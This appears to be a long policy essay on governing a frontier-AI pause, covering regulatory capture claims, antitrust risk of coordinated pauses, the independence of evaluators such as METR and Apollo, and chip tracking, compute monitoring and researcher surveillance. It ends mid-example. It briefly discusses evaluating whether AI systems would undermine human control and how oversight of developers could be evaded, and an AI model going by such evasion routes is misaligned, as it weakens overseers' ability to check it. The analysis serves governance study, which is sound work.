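David Sacks was President Trump's AI "czar" and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, by using fear of AI to get strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. In August he said that any new agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences. He argued that models would wait in long queues for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits.

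Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content. Kahn (2026) reported his claim in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because training and running powerful models takes so much compute. He thought open models were only a partial remedy, since they need compute too, but he wanted rules that would "leave room" for them.

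Kahn sided with Amodei. He pointed out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they have to follow food safety and labour rules that large chains probably find easier to meet. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI. Opening a restaurant is cheap enough that new ones keep replacing those that close, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model even without a regulator.

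After Amodei published his September essay, Sacks changed his approach and told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and don't need anyone's permission to slow down. He added that they have commercial reasons to do so, because they could face enormous liability claims after a serious cyberattack and their customers want predictable products. Sacks wrote that insisting on their preferred regulation first would look like blackmail.

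Much of this is fair. No law stops a company from delaying its own model, and both companies have done so. But liability works poorly against the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Sacks also suggested that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence, but antitrust law may forbid competitors from making such an agreement.

Sacks fears a government agency that Anthropic controls. The critic Dave Karpf worries more about having no effective agency at all. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks have those supervisors only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also objected that Amodei wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. Amodei's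 November essay proposes legislation with licensed evaluators, which partly answers Karpf, but Anthropic would still have a head start in complying.

### What the cut-offs would change

Anthropic's June framework shows how Amodei's exemptions might work. Its cut-offs are $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. Larkfield, with revenue of $50 million, is far below both and would avoid the $10 million approval process, so the cut-offs do answer the complaint about fixed costs for small companies.

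They help medium-sized companies less. For a developer with revenue just over $500 million, the same $10 million is 2 per cent of revenue, a hundred times the share for the competitor with $50 billion. A developer near the line might also limit its growth to stay exempt. Fees that rose gradually with revenue would avoid the sudden jump, although the company would still have to pay its own lawyers and engineers.

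A high threshold would partly answer Sacks's complaint about queues, because an agency with only a handful of companies to assess would need fewer staff to decide on time. He also complained that Anthropic's preferred evaluators would police competitors who are not at the frontier. A high threshold would prevent that at first, but if it stayed fixed, it would cover more companies every year as chips get cheaper.

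Karpf's objection still holds, because Anthropic's advantage, as he describes it, is mainly over other large companies. OpenAI and Google would be above any cut-off and would have to adopt practices that Anthropic chose for itself. Approval of open models would also remain uncertain. The framework would exempt a small developer that published its weights, but a large one would still need approval for a model it could never withdraw.

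Cut-offs would not stop a pause that binds everyone from freezing the leading companies' lead, since small companies could not train a frontier model either. If the pause exempted small companies, it might not prevent much. An H100 chip running at half its full speed would need about 5.6 million hours to reach the framework's compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, the run would cost about $11 million. A start-up with little revenue and a research budget of $200 million could therefore train several such models without ever coming under the framework. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, would cost about $110 million, also within that budget.

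A drafter should use revenue cut-offs to decide which companies pay for approval and how much paperwork each one faces. But the limit on dangerous training has to apply to companies of every size, or investors will move the work to an exempt company.

### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, which means companies cannot defend them by giving a good reason. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are a standard example. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) points out that a coordinated pause has the same form, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

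The risk depends on the design. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met set safety thresholds. Felstead compares three ways to organise this:

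- Each company decides for itself whether to stop, under public pressure. There is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but companies may not stop.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and tells companies when to stop. This is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still halts another's work.
- The companies sign a formal agreement with one another. A court might well find this illegal *per se*.

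To make a pause effective, the companies need firm commitments, ways to check on each other and consequences for cheating, but a plaintiff could use all of these to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

A safety justification might not protect them. In 1978 an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company's lawyers still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue even if the federal government does not.

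On September 18, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NPR, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, and that this will delay improvements to the subscriptions they pay for. To win, the subscribers need to prove that the companies made an agreement. Public essays in favour of slowing down are weak evidence of an agreement if each company was still free to do as it liked.

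Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Sacks described such a request as suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

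Antitrust guidance would help companies with the easier cases, such as sharing safety test results, but it would not stop subscribers or states from suing over a joint halt. Felstead prefers a law that requires developers to stop when their models pass capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. An enforceable pause would therefore remove most of the antitrust problem that a voluntary one creates.

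It would not remove the harm to customers, and companies could still shape the law together. American courts generally protect competitors who lobby jointly, even for rules that would hurt other companies. If legislators let the companies negotiate the limits among themselves, they would legalise the cartel that Sacks fears. It would be safer for the regulator to propose the limits and publicly consult everyone affected. Where companies need to talk to each other, a waiver could cover only safety tests and security, require a government lawyer in the room, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year or two.

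### Who chooses, pays and publishes

Several of the American proposals would rely on third-party evaluators, which are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices. If these evaluators depend on the companies, the companies can influence approvals without lobbying officials.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the company's criteria, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides whether a candidate meets them.

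Most of the argument has been about METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI systems. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and Olson wrote that industry sceptics point to a long list of financial and personal ties. SE Gyges, a blogger whom Karpf quotes, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

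METR's disclosures contradict part of this. METR says it is funded mainly by donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. But it uses "significant free tokens" (free use of the companies' models) for its evaluations, research and engineering. If Anthropic withdrew its tokens, METR would have to pay for access or do less work, so METR is not fully independent by Anthropic's own standard.

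The charge about investors also has some basis. METR lists funding from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and from grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, in which Schmidt also invested. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic could profit from a lenient assessment, although this doesn't show that anyone asked for one. METR also names many donors with no obvious link to Anthropic, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute.

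METR's published work is better evidence of how independent it is than its list of donors, and some of that work is critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

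Access and publication rights limit even an honest evaluator. In October, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the talks. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared with Altman's promise of access like an employee's. The terms vary a great deal:

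| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto on findings about risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
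| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run; a second assessment is under discussion | METR has to agree access and security terms before it starts |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with OpenAI's tests for alignment after training | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

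Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an employee told Apollo about a hidden problem, the public might therefore learn only of that refusal.

None of the OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments, thezvi notes, although that was the main purpose of embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. The published terms support their criticism, though they may resent their former employer. Goodfire, the fourth evaluator, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason to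 soften its criticism.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's largest study of Anthropic so far shows what good access can reveal and how much a company can still hide. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided data on unreleased models, training compute and staff surveys, and METR conducted about 15 interviews.

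METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, it found a rate 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from the use of AI, a number METR considered very uncertain. Anthropic's employees had estimated in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.

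These findings would matter to anyone running a pause, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say which of them depended on hidden evidence. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

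Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but because they justify the same redactions, a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic was protecting the public or its profits. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

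On the same day, METR published a second review, which covered what Anthropic's August risk report had told the public about automated research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the risk report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026). METR would have been much less likely to notice the understatement without access to that data.

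McCandlish said that this assessment was separate from the work of the new embedded evaluators, whose October terms allow only narrowly defined redactions. The first reports under those terms will show how narrow the redactions are in practice. A law could settle this more reliably by giving the regulator the complete report and the public an edited one. An official who had to explain an approval could then read the evidence, and a court could review it privately in a dispute. Thezvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the evidence now.

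Even evaluators with independence and access would still face a scientific problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in her own name, argues that talk of "auditing" companies may be premature. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to disprove. Unlike financial auditors, who can compare accounts with accounting rules, AI evaluators often have to rely on judgement, which makes it easier for a company to favour an evaluator whose judgement it likes.

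### Changing who the evaluators answer to

Karpf compared embedded evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen large fees for consulting as well as auditing, so Andersen could have lost a valuable client by auditing strictly. Congress responded in 2002 by restricting the consulting that auditors can do for their clients and requiring listed companies to fund a new board that inspects auditors.

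A similar levy could pay for AI evaluators. If covered developers paid 0.02 per cent of their revenue into a common fund, the $50 billion company would contribute $10 million. A $50 million company would contribute $10,000 if the law covered it. The fund would pay evaluators a fixed fee whatever they found. It would also need reserves, because a long pause might reduce the companies' revenue just when evaluators had the most work. The law should also require developers to give any evaluator the regulator appoints free access to their models.

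Pooled funding works better if companies cannot choose who assesses them. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate work. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

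This is strong evidence that how auditors are paid and chosen affects their honesty, although the experiment does not show how much each change contributed. AI evaluations would also be harder to recheck than a reading from a chimney. There are also few AI evaluators. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a random draw from so small a group would often select an organisation that lacked the right expertise or had a conflict of interest. Olson reported that some people with ties to Washington were considering starting new evaluators. That would add to the number available, but political connections don't qualify someone to evaluate AI any more than connections to Anthropic do. Until there are more evaluators, the regulator could choose the evaluator itself and publish its reasons.

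Cooling-off periods would address the risk that evaluators favor companies they hope to work for. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and predicts that an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. A two-year ban on joining a company one has assessed would cover the period in which, by Emery and Faccio's figures, hiring a former official helped companies win government contracts. The ban should also stop an evaluation organization from selling itself to a company it has assessed. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows that such a sale is a realistic possibility.

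The two-year ban would reduce the number of recruits. An evaluator who knows only frontier AI would have few other employers to choose from during those two years, so the fund might have to offer higher salaries or continue part of the pay after someone leaves. A five-year ban would probably drive away too many good candidates to be worthwhile.

Giving small companies and the public seats on the board that writes the standards could expose rules that favour incumbents. A representative of companies like Larkfield would notice a rule that requires a needlessly expensive test. But small companies also want to catch up, and might oppose a test that is expensive for good reason, so they cannot stand in for the public. Public members who attend one meeting a month without technical staff will struggle to challenge engineers from OpenAI, so they need paid advisers, access to the evidence, and a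 right to publish a dissent that the board has to answer in writing. The large companies should never hold a majority of the votes.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments decide what results they want from regulation and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to get results. This could bring in expertise that a government agency can't afford.

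Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. A private regulator with four equally large clients would know that strictness might drive one away, and with it a quarter of the regulator's revenue. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the credit-rating agencies that rated the mortgage securities they created, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch such leniency by checking results. That is feasible for frequent harms such as fraud, but a private regulator that was careless about loss of control could have a perfect record until the first disaster.

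Random assignment would stop companies from shopping around for a regulator, but it would also end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark want among private regulators. A drafter could keep some of the benefit by making the regulators compete for the government's approval instead. Several could bid for a three-year contract, and the agency could have a second evaluator secretly repeat a sample of their tests before deciding whose contracts to renew. This would shift most of the influence over the regulators' income from the companies to the official who awards the contracts.

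## Monitoring chips, training runs and researchers

Evaluators test the models that a developer shows them, but to enforce a pause, someone also has to check for models the developer hasn't shown. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task needs much broader access. To be confident that Larkfield has trained nothing in secret, inspectors have to account for all its large groups of chips and most of what runs on them. If the pause restricts research, they also need to know what Larkfield's engineers are working on.

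Scher and colleagues concede an authoritarian risk, which comes partly from central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers. MIRI's treaty lists these powers in unusual detail.

### Registering and locating chips

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would give the Coalition Technical Body a register of its large chip clusters. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval.

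A register reveals fairly little about a company's work. An enemy could use it as a list of military targets, but Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. The power to approve transfers is easier to abuse. The treaty sets no deadline for a decision, so an official could leave Larkfield's new servers in a warehouse for months while approving a competitor's immediately. Since inspectors could still find the chips after a move, the law could safely let a transfer go ahead after 14 days unless an official objected in writing.

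The simplest way to confirm a chip's location is to send someone to look. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments could start doing this immediately if data centres let inspectors in.

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to locate a chip remotely by timing a signal. A trusted server at a known location contacts the chip, which replies with a message that proves its identity. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. Several servers can narrow the area further. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips. It can show which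 country a chip is in without revealing what it is doing, so it is much less intrusive than a permanent inspector.

### Chip tracking in American law

Congress is close to passing a chip-tracking law, although it is meant to stop smuggling to China, not to enforce a pause. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. On December 3, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval congressional leaders needed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both houses still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. In November the Trump administration had discussed the chip measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

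News reports disagree about what the Chip Security Act would require. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described bills that would put location trackers on some chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* summarised a congressional press release, which said the Commerce Department would have to introduce location checks. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reported that the version the House committee passed would not force companies to add trackers or remote off switches. That version would accept some existing security practices and let the Commerce Secretary waive some of the rules.

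ZDNet Korea gives the more detailed account, but it describes the March version, and the final text was not yet public in early December. The difference matters for a future pause because requiring every advanced chip to report its location would leave a later government with a tracking system that it could use for other purposes. Requiring companies only to report missing chips would give officials information about smuggling.

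### Inside the data centre

Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would continuously monitor how each large cluster is used. They could work on site, install cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. They would compare these measurements with the jobs the owner declared.

Suppose Larkfield runs 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours, and its declared jobs account for 690,000. At half the chips' full speed, the missing 30,000 chip-hours could have supplied about 5.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, enough for a training run that needs approval but not for one the treaty bans. The chips may have been idle or broken. An official who wanted to harass Larkfield could still use every small gap as a reason to search its offices, so the rules should specify how large a gap justifies a search.

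Baker and colleagues warn that someone could hide espionage or sabotage functions in the measuring equipment itself. They suggest that both sides use the same simple, published designs, take apart a random sample of the devices, and physically limit how much data can leave them.

Two other powers in the treaty would let officials stop Larkfield's work without proving a violation. Chips must be switched off whenever the Coalition Technical Body decides that its methods cannot show what the chips are doing. A dishonest official would only need to express doubt about Larkfield's data centre, which is much easier than inventing evidence. Inspectors might also use chips that the governing council could disable remotely. The treaty allows lighter inspections of facilities that are sensitive for national security, and a government could apply that label to a favoured company's facilities.

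Nvidia opposes building off switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors, because a single flaw could expose chips that hospitals, banks and laboratories rely on. He accepted software that owners choose to use, such as tools for finding a lost phone. Nvidia also has a commercial interest here, since foreign customers may not want chips that Washington can switch off. But the security concern is well founded. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in certain Intel and AMD security technologies.

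Inspectors may not need the power to shut chips down. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, chips need regular permission to keep running, which they get from other chips belonging to the same owner. Inspectors can see every request but cannot refuse any. If they saw a suspicious job, they would have to persuade a court or regulator to stop it.

Some proposals would also monitor what people ask AI systems. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests automatically scanning users' prompts and the models' answers for signs of banned research. Many AI companies already scan for misuse, but under a pause the government would have a say in what the scanner looks for. It could add political criticism through a software update that users would never notice. Scanning would affect everyone who uses a chatbot, so it is potentially the broadest surveillance power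 in these proposals. At a minimum, the law should fix the permitted search categories and require an outside body to test each new version of the scanner.

### Code, data and copies of models

Inspectors from the United States and China would review Larkfield's code and data for a medium-sized training run, and both countries' inspectors would have to give written approval at the site before the run began. During the run, the Coalition Technical Body could request checkpoints (saved copies of the partly trained model) and could order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities. It could also request the finished model.

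A dishonest inspector could use this access to steal Larkfield's most valuable secrets. The treaty forbids inspectors from removing storage devices or data and requires a record of who looked at what. These rules would make it hard to steal a large model, but Scher notes that secrets about algorithms are often small. An inspector could remember one and tell a competitor or an intelligence agency.

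The treaty's rules on checkpoints also contradict each other. One article requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Another bars any country from accessing a model it did not train unless the owner agrees. If Larkfield handed over a checkpoint, both rules would apply. The simplest solution is to keep checkpoints in a sealed computer at Larkfield's site and let the owner's right to refuse take priority.

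Training data can include private information about people who have nothing to do with AI. If Larkfield trains a medical model on hospital records, inspectors could see thousands of patients' records. Scher and colleagues want strict limits on access for this reason, but leave the details to a later annex.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which require officials to approve training in advance. Checking a run afterwards gives officials fewer opportunities to block a company they dislike, but they might discover a dangerous model only after it exists.

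### The list of permitted techniques

Larkfield's run could use only techniques on a list kept by the Coalition Technical Body. If inspectors found an unlisted technique, it might be a sign that someone had done banned research.

As with chip transfers, officials could favour a competitor by delaying Larkfield's application. Larkfield would also have to explain its method to get it listed, and if the list were public, competitors could learn from the entry. Confidential entries would protect the method but make favouritism harder to detect. One compromise would be to publish how long each application took and the reasons for each refusal, without describing the method.

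### Watching researchers

Many experiments need very few chips, so counting chips reveals little about research, and monitoring research means monitoring people. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

MIRI's treaty suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher's 2026 paper lists 28 possible measures, including monitoring software on work devices, secure offices without personal phones, official review before publication, lie detectors and sting operations. He warns that governments could misuse these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and he does not recommend adopting all of them.

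Screening researchers with lie detectors could implicate many innocent people. A 2003 report by the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent employees would also fail. The number of frontier AI researchers is similar to the 10,000 in this example. Investigators could not tell from the test which of the people who failed were spies, and an official could choose to pursue only those he found troublesome.

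Surveillance would also tend to fall on critics of the pause. The scientists best able to argue publicly that the limits are mistaken also have the skills to break them, so they would be on any reasonable list of people to monitor. The treaty lets a researcher's own government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. That might protect a Larkfield engineer from foreign inspectors but not from her own government, so she would also need a lawyer, a recording of the interview, and a limit on how often officials could question her without new evidence.

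Whistleblowers are a less intrusive source of information because officials do not have to watch everyone. MIRI's treaty would offer them anonymity, protection from retaliation, and asylum for their families. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The Senate has passed a bill that would give the same share to people who report chip smuggling, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards can encourage false reports, so a report alone should not be enough to stop a company's work.

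### Which abuses need an insider

The table separates abuses that officials could commit with their ordinary powers from those that need a dishonest insider.

| Power | Possible abuse | Who could do it | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving chip transfers | Denying computing power to a competitor or critic | The state alone | Waiting times for every applicant |
| Installing measuring devices | Spying or sabotage | A state, usually with help from a supplier or installer | Independent inspection of random devices |
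| Disabling chips | Shutting down an opponent's work | The state alone, or a hacker with the key | A signed record of every order |
| Inspecting code, data and models | Theft of trade secrets | One dishonest inspector | Access records |
| Listing permitted techniques | Blocking a competitor's method | The state alone | Dates and reasons for decisions |
| Scanning prompts | Searching for political opinions | The state, with the operator's cooperation | Outside tests of the scanner |
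| Monitoring researchers | Intimidating critics | The state alone | The reasons for choosing each person |

Exit searches and criminal penalties can deter an inspector from stealing, but they do little against a state that misuses its own powers, because every step may look like routine administration. Someone outside the agency therefore has to be able to compare its decisions.

### What American intelligence agencies did with similar powers

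In 1975 and 1976 a US Senate committee under Frank Church investigated decades of domestic spying. It found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters between 1953 and 1973, and that the National Security Agency had obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The FBI had tried to discredit Martin Luther King, and the tax authorities had started some investigations for political reasons. Presidents of both parties had used or tolerated such methods, so the abuses did not depend on one unusually bad leader.

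In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a special court to approve surveillance. A section added in 2008 lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without a warrant for each person. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search it.

In 2023 the government released an opinion from that court describing more than 278,000 improper FBI searches over several years. In one case an analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Justice Department reviewers thought only eight of the search terms had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. The FBI also improperly searched for people arrested during the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

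The FBI then changed its system so that employees had to choose to search this data, instead of including it by default, and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Official figures show that the number of search terms connected to Americans fell from about 3 million in the year to November 2021 to 57,094 two years later, and 5,518 the year after that. These figures include proper searches as well as improper ones, so they do not measure abuse directly, but they suggest that default settings and approval rules made a large difference. Reviewers could find the improper searches because the system had recorded them.

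In 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi military. Countries therefore have good reason to check what inspectors bring into their data centres.

### How chemical-weapons inspectors limit what they see

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into private factories but lets the owners protect their secrets. During a challenge inspection, which a country can request at short notice when it suspects a violation, the host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also let inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and limit chemical tests to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty. These rules let inspectors check whether a factory is making nerve gas without revealing how it makes a new medicine.

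If the owner restricts access, the host country has to make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is following the rules. Otherwise owners could use claims of secrecy to hide violations. The United States goes further and refuses to let samples leave the country for analysis, which protects its companies but makes independent checks harder. Routine inspections have worked for decades, but Scher notes that no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so this part of the system has never been tested in a real dispute.

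Chemists can identify a listed substance with standard equipment, but nobody has a comparably reliable test for whether a training method will lead to superintelligence. Such a test would be harder to design than a chemical one.

### Confirming compliance without revealing the data

A computer can check Larkfield's secrets and report only whether it followed a rule. Combining methods from Baker and colleagues, a check on a training run could work like this:

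1. Larkfield records a digital fingerprint, or hash, of its code, its data and each checkpoint. A hash is a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the original, but does not reveal what the original contains.
2. The inspectors pick random segments of the run after Larkfield has recorded the hashes, so Larkfield cannot prepare only the segments they will check.
3. A separate computer repeats those segments and compares the results with the next checkpoints.
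4. The same computer tests whether the run followed the agreed rule, such as a limit on compute.
5. It reports "pass" or "fail", and Larkfield checks that nothing else leaves the room.

Neither side has to trust the other with the whole process. The inspectors supply and protect the computer, so Larkfield cannot fake the result. Larkfield controls the building and its outside connections, so the inspectors cannot take its data.

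A pass-or-fail answer carries one bit of information. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so even 1,000 answers would reveal almost nothing about the weights. But a single answer can still reveal something damaging, such as whether the training data contains a particular patient's records or a journalist's emails. Larkfield should therefore be able to see and challenge the questions before the computer runs them. If a test has to stay secret to prevent cheating, an independent expert could review it instead.

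Confidential Computing, a security feature in some AI chips, could make the separate computer unnecessary. It lets two parties run a program they have both approved on their combined encrypted data, without either seeing the other's data. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology non-profit. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a related method for older chips, in which training produces a certificate that a regulator can check later to confirm that a company used a particular privacy technique.

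Tamper-evident logs would help expose abuse by inspectors as well as by companies. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if an official deletes the record of a search, the hash in the next entry no longer matches. The official could recalculate all the later hashes, so several independent parties should keep copies of the latest one. A log can't prove that a search was justified, and it is useless if officials can search without creating an entry.

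Independent inspectors working in parallel provide another check. MIRI's treaty has the United States and China verify compliance separately, which makes it harder for either to invent or conceal a violation. But this also gives two intelligence services access to Larkfield's secrets, and because the treaty lets either team block a run, the second team adds another opportunity for abuse. It would be safer to let either team start an investigation but require both to agree on the facts before anyone shuts Larkfield down, with a court deciding if they disagree.

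### Splitting the key to a chip

Chip designers could also prevent any single official from changing what a chip is allowed to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals in which a large training run starts only after all the required parties have signed it cryptographically. A less rigid version would require signatures from any three of five key holders.

Cryptographers have known how to split a key in this way since 1979, when Adi Shamir published a method based on curves. Suppose the secret key is 7. Someone hides it in the equation

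*y* = 7 + 2*x* + *x*<sup>2</sup>

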